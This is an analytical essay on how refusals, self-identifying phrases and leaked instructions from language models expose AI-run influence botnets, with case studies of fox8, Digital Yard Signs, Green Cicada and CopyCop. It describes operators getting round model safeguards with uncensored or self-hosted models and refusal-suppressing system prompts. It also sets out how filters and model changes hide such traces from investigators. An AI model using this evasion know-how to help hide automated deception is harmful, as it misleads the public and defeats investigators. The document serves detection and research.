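# AI safety behaviours as forensic traces of automated influence operations

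## What counts as a trace, and who can see it

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and exile movements run such operations, as do advertising firms that sell the service to clients. They usually use social media accounts that pose as ordinary people. A social bot is an account run wholly or partly by software, and a botnet is a set of social bots under common control. (Security engineers use "botnet" differently, to mean a network of hacked computers.) *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) recounts that early bots were often easy to spot because they had simple profiles and repeated the same messages. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, removed that weakness by generating fresh, fluent text for every account.

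Language models refuse some requests, identify themselves as AI, and write in recognisable ways. When an operator uses a model to run fake accounts, these behaviours can leave evidence, such as a refusal message published by mistake, a telltale phrase, or a log of the refused request at the company that serves the model. How useful a trace is depends on who can see it and how soon operators learn to remove it.

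An influence operation is defined by deception about who is speaking, even if the content is true. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes operators as typically concealing an activity's "origin, sponsorship, or coordination". In one campaign described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators in China posed as Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills, and their posts on X linked to legitimate news stories.

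Influence operations are usually only partly automated. According to *On Capturing the Narrative*, in many campaigns a model produces text in bulk while people select, edit and post it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the word "swarm" only for groups of AI agents that maintain identities, adapt to feedback and pursue a goal with some autonomy. It finds no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

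### The path of one post

A Kenyan case in Anthropic's report followed about the simplest path from operator to platform. One operator chose the topic, talking points and hashtags, then asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that read like spontaneous grassroots comment. Claude returned the posts with their character counts, and in several sessions it put them in a small widget that let the operator copy the whole batch at once. Fake accounts on a single platform then posted the messages.

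An operator in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District automated most of these steps. A script named fake_news_3.py sent requests to Claude through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it, and received fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The output moved through cloud folders and became audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance.

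Suppose the model declines one of these requests and returns an apology. Someone copying tweets by hand would probably notice it, but a script that doesn't check the text would post it under the name of an invented citizen. The result is a self-revealing post, a public post containing text that shows a language model wrote it. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a study of the "fox8" botnet on Twitter, Yang and Menczer (2023) attribute such posts to the lack of a filter.

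The posting software leaves different evidence, because it has to log in to each account and hide that one operator controls them all. A commercial system aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a company in Istanbul, managed over 1,000 fake X accounts. Each account went through a warm-up period before use, and the software regularly renewed its cookies and IP address. Operators sometimes use the model to build this software too. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, so OpenAI held a record of work separate from the published posts.

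### Why models refuse and call themselves AI

A language model trained only on large amounts of text will continue almost any passage, harmful or harmless. Its maker then tunes it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample replies and further training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. The maker's usage policies determine which requests the model should decline. Yang and Menczer list harmful content, disinformation and tailored financial advice among the violations of ChatGPT's policies in 2023. ChatGPT answered such requests with a standardised message saying that it was an AI language model and could not comply. The wording barely varied, so anyone could search a social network for it. ChatGPT also called itself an AI language model when a request was beyond its abilities, such as browsing Twitter, rather than against policy.

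Refusals have since changed shape. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's older training as a yes-or-no decision about the request: the model either complied in full or produced a line such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." For GPT-5 the company trained on the safety of the output instead. The reward for a reply is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

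r = h × s

Here, s measures how well the reply follows the safety policy, and h measures how helpful it is. A reply that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare apology is safe but gets little reward because h is low. The model therefore gets the most reward for a limited answer, or for a refusal that gives reasons and offers alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift across research on safety training.

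A refusal that discusses one particular request shares less wording with other refusals, and a softened answer can pass as an ordinary post. Investigators therefore probably have fewer identical apologies to search for.

Habits of style come from general tuning for clear and agreeable answers, which affects word choice, punctuation and structure in every reply, including replies to harmless requests. The resulting statistical pattern is called a stylistic fingerprint. No policy triggers it, and unlike a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the text on purpose, it wasn't designed to disclose anything. It is present in nearly every post, but in any single post it is weaker evidence than a published refusal, which is rare but hard to explain away. Operators can also ask for a different style, and several in Anthropic's report told Claude to remove the marks of automated text.

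### Who sees what

Evidence from a single operation ends up in several places, and no one normally holds all of it.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Posts, profiles, public follower links, posting times | Logins, devices, prompts |
| The platform that hosts the accounts | All of that, plus logins, devices, IP addresses and exact timing | Prompts, and which model wrote a post |
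| The provider that serves the model | Prompts, replies, refusals, account and payment details, IP addresses | Where the text ends up, and anything another model wrote |

Anthropic, as a model provider, can catch an operation while its operators are still planning it, but says that its visibility "ends once it's live". After that, its investigators depend on public posts and on what other companies share. Providers can still find their models' output at this stage. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI found comments from its model on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. The comments promoted a supposed research institute, but the articles on the institute's website had not come from OpenAI's models.

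Operators can further limit what a provider sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that some use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only part of the operation. Others can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so that no provider logs the prompts.

Outside investigators can also see less than before. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, say that restrictions platforms imposed on data access in 2024 and 2025 have hampered open-source investigation. The loss is serious because most public attributions depend on platform data, according to *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a study from NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications centre in Riga.

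### Four questions

Investigators use traces to work out whether a text was machine-written, whether an account is automated, whether accounts belong together, and who runs them. An answer to one of these questions is weaker evidence about the others than it may seem.

Machine-written text does not prove that an account is automated, since a person can paste it in, and many honest users have a chatbot polish their posts. An account that posts human-written text may still belong to an influence operation. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the Russian-promoted institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on another Russian front, in Latin America, where much of the published material appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know whom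 they were working for.

Automation and coordination are also distinct. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found almost no correlation between how closely Twitter accounts acted together and their scores on Botometer, a tool that rates how bot-like an account is, although one community did have higher automation scores overall. Coordination is not proof of deception, and deception can occur without it. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the examples of activists who coordinate openly under their own names and a person who runs a single fake account alone. Many studies nevertheless use bot scores as a stand-in for inauthenticity, which the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) warns produces both false positives and false negatives.

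To show that accounts belong to the same operation, an investigator has to compare them, looking for shared links, near-simultaneous posts or dense mutual following. A detector that reads one message at a time cannot make these comparisons. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes this limit and also reports that such detectors are unreliable on short posts.

The hardest question is who runs the accounts, and Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of answer. An investigator may establish only the country from which people staged the operation, or may link those people to an organisation. Better evidence ties the organisation to a government, for instance through a procurement contract. At best, the investigator can name the individuals and the authority they worked under. A leaked refusal helps with none of this, because it points to a model that anyone could have used. Even a provider that has the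 prompts may be unable to identify the operators. OpenAI judged that one cluster in its June 2026 report served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

### How much a trace should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives a way to weigh a trace:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an account is of the kind the investigator is looking for, before anyone looks at the trace. They come from the base rate, the share of examined accounts that are of that kind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the trace if the account is of that kind, divided by the probability of finding it if the account is not. A ratio of 1 means the trace is no evidence either way.

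Suppose a detector flags 90% of bots and 5% of human accounts. Its likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. In a laboratory sample with equal numbers of bots and humans, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 18 to 1, and a flagged account is a bot about 95% of the time. On a platform where one account in 100 is a bot, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 18 to 99, and a flagged account is a bot only about 15% of the time. Among 10,000 accounts there, the detector catches 90 of the 100 bots and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 humans. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but the platform has so many more humans than bots that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

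Yang and Menczer ran into this problem with a real detector. They chose a threshold using a sample with equal numbers of bots and humans, then applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts and classified 815 as bots. When they checked the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. The test was partly at fault, since many human accounts in the original sample also scored above the threshold. But because such bots are rare on Twitter, false positives outnumbered the bots it correctly flagged.

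The likelihood ratio also depends on the question. A refusal posted word for word is strong evidence that a model wrote the text, but weaker evidence that the account is automated, because people quote chatbots for fun. For a provider, a request to translate a paragraph or write a short program has a ratio close to 1, because innocent users often make the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) sets out a policy of looking for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges. Several weak traces can add up to a strong case, but an investigator can multiply their ratios only if the traces are independent. For example, ten refusals that leaked through one broken script are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

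### The operators who get caught

Nearly everything known about these traces comes from exposed operations, and careless operations are more likely to be exposed. If investigators find botnets by searching for leaked refusals, every botnet they find will have leaked refusals. The share of all botnets that leak refusals remains unknown, and so does the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Yang and Menczer say their botnet is probably "the tip of the iceberg", since other operators may be less sloppy.

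Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Most of the content in its influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement, partly because the company stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience.

A similar bias exists within a botnet that leaks refusals. Hostile instructions trigger refusals and friendly ones rarely do, so the leaked posts overstate how much of the operator's output was hostile.

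## Refusals posted by mistake: the fox8 botnet

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, people began searching Twitter for the phrases it used to refuse requests. On 17 April the programmer Willison (2023), in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, noted that the phrase brought up hundreds of accounts that GPT models were clearly running. An online researcher known as Conspirador Norteño searched for a different phrase, an apology, and found a spam network of at least 59,645 accounts, according to VICE's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet and It Has an Obvious Tell*. Most of the accounts were created between 2010 and 2016. Some had a few old tweets on unrelated subjects and then nothing for years, which suggested to Norteño that the spammers had bought or hijacked them.

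VICE also ran into the method's main weakness, which is that a search for the phrase returned other posts along with the spam. Many people were posting ChatGPT's apologies as jokes, and some bots that openly used ChatGPT posted them whenever they couldn't fulfil a user's request.

Yang and Menczer turned the search into a study, and they credit Norteño and one other Twitter user with the idea. They released it in mid-2023 and published the journal version in May 2024. The study describes Twitter and ChatGPT as they were in late 2022 and early 2023.

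### From a phrase to a botnet

Yang and Menczer used Twitter's historical search to collect 12,226 tweets containing "as an ai language model", posted by 9,112 accounts between 1 October 2022 and 23 April 2023. They then checked 100 of the accounts by hand. Of these, 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting something ChatGPT had written. The other 24 looked like bots, though Yang and Menczer warn that the text is too natural for them to be certain. An account that had posted the phrase was therefore about three times as likely to belong to a person as to a bot.

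While checking accounts by hand, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like ones kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The first is unrelated to fox8.com, a real news outlet. Of the accounts from the phrase search, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the three sites. The researchers named this group the fox8 botnet.

The three websites looked like ordinary news outlets. Their owner registered two of them on 8 February 2023 and the third a day later. The owner's identity was hidden in the registration records. The sites shared an IP address and apparently a WordPress theme. They took their articles from established publications such as Vox and Forbes, gave no details of any editors, and showed pop-ups prompting visitors to install suspicious software.

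The accounts' behaviour also suggested a single operator. On average, each followed about 13 others in the botnet and had about 13 followers within it, with little variation between accounts. Follower counts among ordinary users vary far more, and many have few followers. The fox8 accounts also replied to each other more than chance would explain. The probability of a reply between any two of them was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for pairs among the other 7,972 accounts from the phrase search. Yang and Menczer chose that comparison group because its accounts had all mentioned AI, whereas random Twitter users would hardly ever interact.

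However, the comparison group also included bots. If the 24% bot rate from the hand check holds for all 9,112 accounts in the search, about 2,200 were bots, and fox8 makes up only about half of them. Because the hand check covered only 100 accounts, the estimate ranges from roughly 1,500 to 3,000. Even the low end implies several hundred bots that belonged to other networks or to none, and the study did not investigate them.

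Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, like those in Norteño's network, though Yang and Menczer do not say how the operator got them. Many posted selfies taken from Instagram and other sites. On average, their activity was 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. The bots clustered around that mix, while human accounts varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that one program chose each bot's next action at random from fixed probabilities.

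The botnet's purpose seems to have been commercial. The bots' profiles, their hashtags and the outside accounts they promoted mostly concerned cryptocurrency, and Menczer describes the network in Stuff (2026) as involved in crypto scams. Fox8 shows what can go wrong when someone runs fake personas with ChatGPT, but it is only indirect evidence about political operations, whose operators may have more money and take more care.

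### What the leaked posts gave away

For each account Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets. They found 1,205 self-revealing ones and sorted them by hand.

| Why the model mentioned being an AI | Tweets | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% | An apology citing OpenAI's content policy |
| Task beyond the model's abilities | 148 | 12.3% | An apology for being unable to open particular tweets and answer them |
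| Other forbidden request | 49 | 4.1% | A refusal to give investment advice or predict share prices |
| Positive content | 23 | 1.9% | A cheerful message with a #positivity hashtag |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% | A joke about an AI not having to pay taxes |

Some of the tweets mentioned OpenAI by name, which is the main reason to think the botnet used ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer could not see the prompts, so they inferred the requests from the replies. The 980 refusals in the first row mean that the operator repeatedly asked for hostile material, but they don't show that most requests were hostile.

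The 148 failures in the second row show more about how the system worked. ChatGPT apologised for being unable to play games or assess links, and sometimes asked for more information. These messages often appeared in replies to other users. Yang and Menczer conclude that the operator was using ChatGPT to hold conversations, including between bots. The apologies about particular tweets also suggest that the software sometimes gave the model a link or reference to a tweet without its text, although Yang and Menczer do not draw this conclusion.

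In the last two rows, the model wrote the upbeat message or joke the operator wanted, but also called itself an AI language model. An operator who filtered out apologies would have missed these posts.

Many of the tweets that linked to the three websites had text that didn't match the article, and some of those tweets revealed that an AI had written them. Yang and Menczer took this as a sign that ChatGPT was writing the promotional posts too. They could not establish that ChatGPT had written everything the accounts posted.

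### Would a detector have found the botnet?

Yang and Menczer also tested whether existing tools could have found the accounts without the leaks. Botometer scores an account from 0 to 5 using over 1,000 features. With a cutoff of 2.5, its recall (the share of real bots it flags) was close to zero on the overall score and every sub-score. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and each fox8 account looked human on its own. According to Yang and Menczer, even human experts could not easily tell that the accounts were bots.

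They then tried two tools that look for machine-written text. GPTZero needs at least 250 characters, so they joined each account's tweets into one document. The tool gave both the documents and their individual sentences a near-zero probability of being machine-written, even for tweets in which ChatGPT called itself an AI language model.

OpenAI had released its own text classifier in January 2023, with a web page that required at least 1,000 characters. The combined tweets again mostly scored near zero, on a scale of 0 to 100. But Yang and Menczer found that the service behind the web page accepted text of any length, and they sent it the tweets one by one. The self-revealing tweets mostly scored very high, and the scores of the other tweets were spread across the whole range.

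That was enough to build a simple test for accounts: average the scores of an account's tweets and call it a bot if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold they needed human accounts for comparison. They took 1,140 from older research datasets, whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT and so were very unlikely to contain machine-written text. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots:

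F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best threshold was 52.7, with an F1 of 0.84. A perfect test would score 1.

The bots averaged 57.7 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the humans averaged 48.6 with a standard deviation of 9.7. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 52.7 would catch about 97% of the bots but also flag about a third of the humans, which is a serious weakness. Those rates give an F1 of 0.84 despite the many false positives. Yang and Menczer also chose the threshold on the same accounts they used to test it, which tends to inflate the result.

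The test's failure on random Twitter accounts, 41% of which it flagged, is therefore less surprising than it first looks. Very short tweets made it worse. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, and many of the highest-scoring accounts that Yang and Menczer checked by hand had only one or two such tweets. When they kept only accounts with at least four usable tweets, the scores no longer differed significantly from those of the older human sample. OpenAI had warned that the classifier was less accurate on short texts, a major limitation on Twitter.

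Shared websites, shared hashtags and mutual replies would have exposed fox8 far better than any of the detectors. Yang and Menczer doubt that the same signals would expose other botnets, since another operator would promote other sites and might connect the accounts differently.

### How many accounts never leaked?

Every account in the fox8 sample had posted the phrase, because Yang and Menczer drew the sample from the phrase search. Subtracting the 7,972 accounts in the comparison group from the 9,112 in the search leaves exactly the 1,140 in the sample. If the same operator also ran accounts that never posted the phrase, the study could not count them.

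A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from the study, shows how hard it is to keep a large botnet free of leaks. If each post has a probability p of being a leak, an account with n posts leaks at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The fox8 accounts averaged about 150 tweets each, so 1,205 leaks come to about 0.7% of posts. (*TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a newer detector trained on fox8 data, counts 149,783 bot tweets in the published dataset, which would make the rate 0.8%.) At 0.7%, an account that posts 150 tweets has a 65% chance of leaking at least once. If the operator added a filter that stopped 95% of leaks, the rate per post would fall to 0.035% and the chance per account to about 5%. A network of 1,000 accounts would still have about 50 that leaked at least once. To bring that expected number down to one, the filter would have to stop about 99.9%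 of leaks.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but leaks from one broken script are not. Its leak rate also comes from accounts already known to have leaked, so it is too high for the network as a whole.

The study's own counts suggest that a leak rate of 0.7% is about ten times too high. At that rate, the accounts that leaked should have averaged about 1.6 leaks each, but the fox8 accounts averaged 1.06. An average that low would be normal if around 0.07% of posts were leaks. In that case, only about one account in ten would have leaked at all, so the network would have had some 10,000 accounts, and Yang and Menczer would have seen a tenth of them.

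That figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate. For some accounts, the leaked tweet may have been older than the 200 that Yang and Menczer collected, and the operator may have deleted others. Either would lower the average even if there were no large hidden network. Still, few accounts leaked more than one such tweet, which suggests that many leaked none. At the lower rate, the 95% filter would leave about six exposed accounts in 1,000 instead of 50.

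Searching Twitter for links to the three websites might have found members of the botnet that the phrase search missed. About 3% of the bots' tweets linked to one of these sites, and at that rate an account with 150 tweets would almost certainly have posted at least one such link, whether or not it had ever leaked a refusal. Even one exposed account could be enough to start such an investigation if it shares links with the rest.

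The way Yang and Menczer selected the accounts also matters for later research that uses their data. *POLAR* (2026), for example, uses the fox8 accounts to test a method for comparing users' language, with phrases such as "as an AI" among the signs of a bot. It treats this test as a sanity check, which is about as much as the data can support, because every account in the botnet has leaked such phrases and is easy to detect with a method that looks for them.

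### The same mistake elsewhere

ChatGPT's stock phrases also turned up in Amazon reviews, where VICE found them in April 2023. One review, of a waist trimmer, opened with a reply agreeing to write something positive about the product. Another contained a disclaimer that the model had no experience of using products, followed by a negative review. The account that posted it had posted five reviews in a day. But a third reviewer had openly asked an AI to review her own book and was quoting its answer, much like the people who quoted ChatGPT on Twitter.

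In *Rise of the Newsbots* (1 May 2023), Sadeghi and Arvanitis of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified 49 news sites that AI appeared to write almost entirely. NewsGuard's researchers searched for chatbot phrases, including "my cutoff date in September 2021", and also ran articles through GPTZero, according to the Bangkok Post. Every site they analysed had published at least one error message, so this sample, like fox8, leaves out operations that never published one. After a later search for sites that used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles, NewsGuard said in its *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) that there were probably hundreds or thousands more that it couldn't identify because they had never published an error message.

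By January 2024, refusals were appearing in the titles of Amazon listings. Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found a chest of drawers whose name was an apology citing OpenAI's policy. Amazon removed the titles and said it was improving its review systems, according to the OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024).

These sellers, reviewers and website owners mostly wanted money. Better evidence about political campaigns came in May 2024, when OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted five covert operations in three months. According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI disrupts five covert influence operations*, some of the operators had published refusals from OpenAI's models on social media and on their websites. The Record names one of these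 careless operations as Bad Grammar and quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators were "as prone to human error as previous generations have been". OpenAI could see how the operators used its models, so it did not have to rely on searching the public web for leaked phrases. Its cases are therefore a useful check on fox8. People running political operations made the same mistake as people running crypto scams, though five operations are too few to estimate how often.

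### What Yang and Menczer expected next

Yang and Menczer predicted that bots would probably stop posting self-revealing tweets. The easiest fix was a keyword filter. Every example they print from the fox8 leaks contains the words "AI language model", so filtering for that phrase would have caught most of the self-revealing tweets. Operators could also switch to an open-weight model without safeguards or train a model specifically for malicious use, and some later changed models. Using an uncensored model, one retrained to refuse little or nothing, prevents most refusals from being written, so few are left for a filter to catch.

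They also expected bots to become more autonomous. The fox8 software followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write text, but experimental agents could already choose their own actions and use search engines and other tools. Image generators would let operators replace stolen selfies, which investigators can sometimes trace to their original owners.

They advised investigators to search for other refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot generate", and to look beyond Twitter. They wanted developers to use text from real botnets to train detectors for short posts. They also suggested that regulators might require platforms to make accounts prove their content is organic before showing it to a large audience.

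Much of this work depended on access to Twitter's data. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its API around the time of the study, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their work or find new botnets in the same way.

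## How operators responded, and how quickly

Yang and Menczer expected self-revealing posts to die out as operators filtered their output or moved to models that refuse less. Researchers followed three operations between 2024 and 2026, and their findings help date what happened instead. The operations were a pro-Republican botnet in the United States, a network of X accounts linked to China, and a Russian chain of fake news sites. The operators of the botnet and the news sites turned to uncensored models, but both kept publishing text that revealed a model had written it. Few of these later leaks were refusals, so a search for ChatGPT's earlier apology phrases would have missed most of them.

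### Digital Yard Signs

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 accounts on X that had posted over 130,000 times by September 2024. The paper dates the first post to 23 January 2024, although its summary puts the start in March.

The accounts posed as American conservatives. They had European-sounding names, and many used pictures of Donald Trump, soldiers, families or Christian symbols. They supported Trump for president and attacked four Democratic Senate candidates. They also took sides in two Republican primaries, posting over 1,200 times about an Ohio Senate race and over 2,800 times about an Arizona House race. The candidates they backed lost both primaries. Many other posts were about sport, which Linvill and Warren take to be camouflage.

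Every post was a reply to someone else's post, and the accounts never answered anyone who wrote back. They averaged only 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, so replying gave them an audience they would not otherwise have had. A typical reply got a few dozen views. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts.

The first known leak came on 7 May 2024, when one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI and offering to answer questions. The message reads like a chatbot's answer to a greeting or an empty request rather than a refusal, so the software had probably failed to pass on the senator's post or the operator's instructions.

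In June the operator switched to Dolphin, an uncensored open-weight model made by Eric Hartford. Linvill and Warren could tell because the posts often contained the model's name. They give no reason for the switch, and nothing shows that the May leak caused it. OpenAI may have closed the operator's account. The operator may also have wanted a cheaper model, because the network's output rose sharply in mid-June, shortly before Trump's debate with Joe Biden.

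Dolphin produced a new kind of leak. After writing a post, the model often added a note about how it had followed its instructions, and the software published both. In one note, the model wrote that it had followed the instruction not to mention Israel. In another, it wrote that a baseball post avoided gambling and stayed within the character limit. In a third, it wrote that it had assumed the user wanted a right-wing view.

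These are prompt leaks, and investigators learned more from them than from the May post, which identified only the company behind the model. The notes exposed the operator's own rules, including one to avoid a certain topic. No reader could have inferred that rule from the posts, because an avoided topic doesn't appear in them.

Other leaked sentences made no sense in a political reply. Linvill and Warren recognised them as pieces of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Hartford had published this prompt on his blog as a way to suppress refusals further. One of the leaked posts was still a refusal, containing an apology that writing the tweet went against the model's programming, followed by a note that this answer complied with the request.

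So removing refusals did not stop the self-revealing posts. Makers train chatbots to be helpful as well as safe, and a helpful assistant often explains what it has done. Dolphin had lost most of its refusals but still added explanations. The operator also still had no check on the model's text before it was posted to X, which was the underlying fault. A filter for apologies or the words "AI language model" would have missed nearly all of the notes.

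Linvill and Warren do not count the leaks, so it is unclear whether the new model leaked more often than the old one. The leaks also did not identify the operator. The researchers thought the network was too large and too skilfully built to be the work of a lone enthusiast, and its targets too local for a foreign state. They considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely.

### Green Cicada in 2024 and 2026

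On 13 August 2024 the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) announced that it had found a network of at least 5,000 X accounts controlled by a single system built on a language model, which it named Green Cicada. The system took divisive posts by real users, mostly about American politics, and reworded them as new posts and replies. Most of the accounts were dormant, but activity had risen sharply in July.

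CyberCX judged from the malformed output that the system was still under development. CyberCX also thought one person with high-end consumer hardware could have built and run it. The evidence suggested a connection to China. The system probably used a Chinese-language model, and CyberCX found links to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu.

The errors in 2024 were conspicuous. According to a CyberCX press release, some accounts malfunctioned and produced the same AI-generated response. The Australian news site Crikey (2026) later recounted that some posts opened with "As an AI language model" and then said that the model had to follow principles set by the Chinese government. Crikey describes this as a leaked instruction, but a model trained to comply with Chinese rules might also produce such a sentence without any instruction from the operator. In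 either case, the sentence is better evidence of the model's origin than of who was using it.

D'Souza (2024), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, looked at accounts that seemed to belong to the network and found profile photos that anyone could trace to Russian websites. Generated faces would have been harder to trace.

The operators corrected some of these errors while CyberCX was watching. The Cyber Express's *5,000 AI-Controlled Fake X Accounts Linked to China Disinformation Campaign* (2024) reports that malformed outputs became less common. CyberCX gives no dates for the corrections, so it is unclear how quickly the operators made them. The company expected a mature version of the system to be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect.

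A related network became public about eighteen months later. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes accounts that claimed to be from Australia, the United States or the Philippines but very likely originated in China. Crikey counts 27 accounts posing as Australians, 62 as Americans and 41 as Filipinos. The accounts mixed posts about local life with praise for Chinese culture, and in November 2025 accounts from all three groups promoted corruption allegations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

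The most important change was in the accounts the operators used. They had stolen the Australian accounts from real people, and the content of several changed completely around June 2025. A stolen account comes with a history and an audience. The Australian accounts averaged 650 followers, and some hijacked profiles had between 3,000 and 68,000.

Other weaknesses remained. The Clemson researchers found phrasing, word counts, hashtag use and network structure similar to those of the 2024 accounts, and the profile pictures were still photographs of real people taken without permission. One account still published a request from the model for the news event it was supposed to write about. Another, posing as an American, recommended a local farmers' market with a picture that carried the watermark of CCTV, China's state broadcaster, which no text filter would have caught.

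The request for a news event appeared because a program had left the news out of the prompt, not because of safety training. An uncensored model would produce the same request, since it could not do the task without the missing text. Missing prompt text also caused some of fox8's leaks in 2023.

The strength of this evidence about adaptation depends on whether the same people ran both networks. Two unrelated groups using the same model could produce similar wording and word counts. A shared network structure is harder to explain that way, but Crikey reports no proof of who ran either network. If the operators were different, the leak in the later network shows only that a new group made the same mistake as an earlier one.

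### CopyCop moves to its own servers

CopyCop runs fake news websites instead of fake personas, but it leaves similar traces because a language model fills the sites with rewritten articles from real outlets. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future first identified the network in early March 2024, according to its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). By September 2025, the operators had set up more than 300 sites that year, according to the company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The company judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

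Recorded Future also concluded that CopyCop very likely uses uncensored models on its own servers instead of a commercial provider. The Washington Post reported the servers in October 2024, and both it and the US Treasury said the GRU had paid for them. In March 2025 a web address tied to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a common chat interface for self-hosted models. Dougan told French journalists in June 2025 that he hosted his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. The login page and the script support his claim, which would be weak evidence alone because he has set up websites to mock the researchers who study him.

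The evidence on which model Dougan used is weaker. Recorded Future names two candidates, both uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one of them from the Dolphin family. Dougan had spoken of using an uncensored Llama model, and a leaked passage on one of the sites gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff that Meta lists. But models often misstate their own cutoff, as Recorded Future acknowledges. It chose the two candidates because they were the most popular of their kind, so they are only reasonable guesses. The report also calls the base model Llama 3.1 at one point, although both candidates derive from the earlier Llama 3.

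The sources don't give a date for the move. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so if Recorded Future is right about the model, the operators adopted it sometime in the six months before the Washington Post's article.

The leaks continued on the new servers. On 19 February 2025, a site called Bayou City News published model output containing a restatement of the task, a notice that the model could not visit websites and a mention of its cutoff date. In June, a fabricated story about Russian plans to retaliate against Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Another leaked passage included a request for more context because the input text was unclear.

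Two of these passages mention JSON, a format that divides text into labelled fields so that a program can place the headline and body correctly. If a model writes conversational text instead of filling in the fields, that text can end up in the article. Recorded Future suspects that uncensoring made this worse, because the methods that remove refusals can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions.

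If so, operators who remove one kind of leak make another more likely. Dolphin's notes in the American botnet fit this explanation, but neither case tests it. Small models also handle strict formats less reliably than large ones, with or without their safeguards, and fox8 leaked plenty of text from an ordinary version of ChatGPT. A test would give the same prompts to an original model and its uncensored version and count the stray remarks from each.

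Self-hosting left new traces. Dougan's servers hid the prompts from any provider, but they also gave investigators a public login page and a financial link to the GRU.

### How long the traces lasted

The dates allow a rough comparison of the three operations.

| Operation | First known trace | Change | Interval | Later traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Yard Signs | Post naming OpenAI, 7 May 2024 | Switch to Dolphin, June 2024 | 25 to 54 days | Notes about following instructions |
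| Green Cicada and the related network | Identical AI replies, by August 2024 | Hijacked accounts, from about June 2025 | About 10 months, if the operator was the same | Request for a missing news event; CCTV watermark |
| CopyCop | AI-rewritten articles, early March 2024 | Self-hosted uncensored model, by October 2024 | Less than 8 months | Notes about the rewrite; server login page |

The intervals run from the first reported trace to the first sign of a change, so they only roughly measure how quickly operators react. Earlier leaks may have gone unnoticed, for example during the 105 days that the American botnet posted before its first known leak. An operator may also have changed models for reasons unrelated to any leak.

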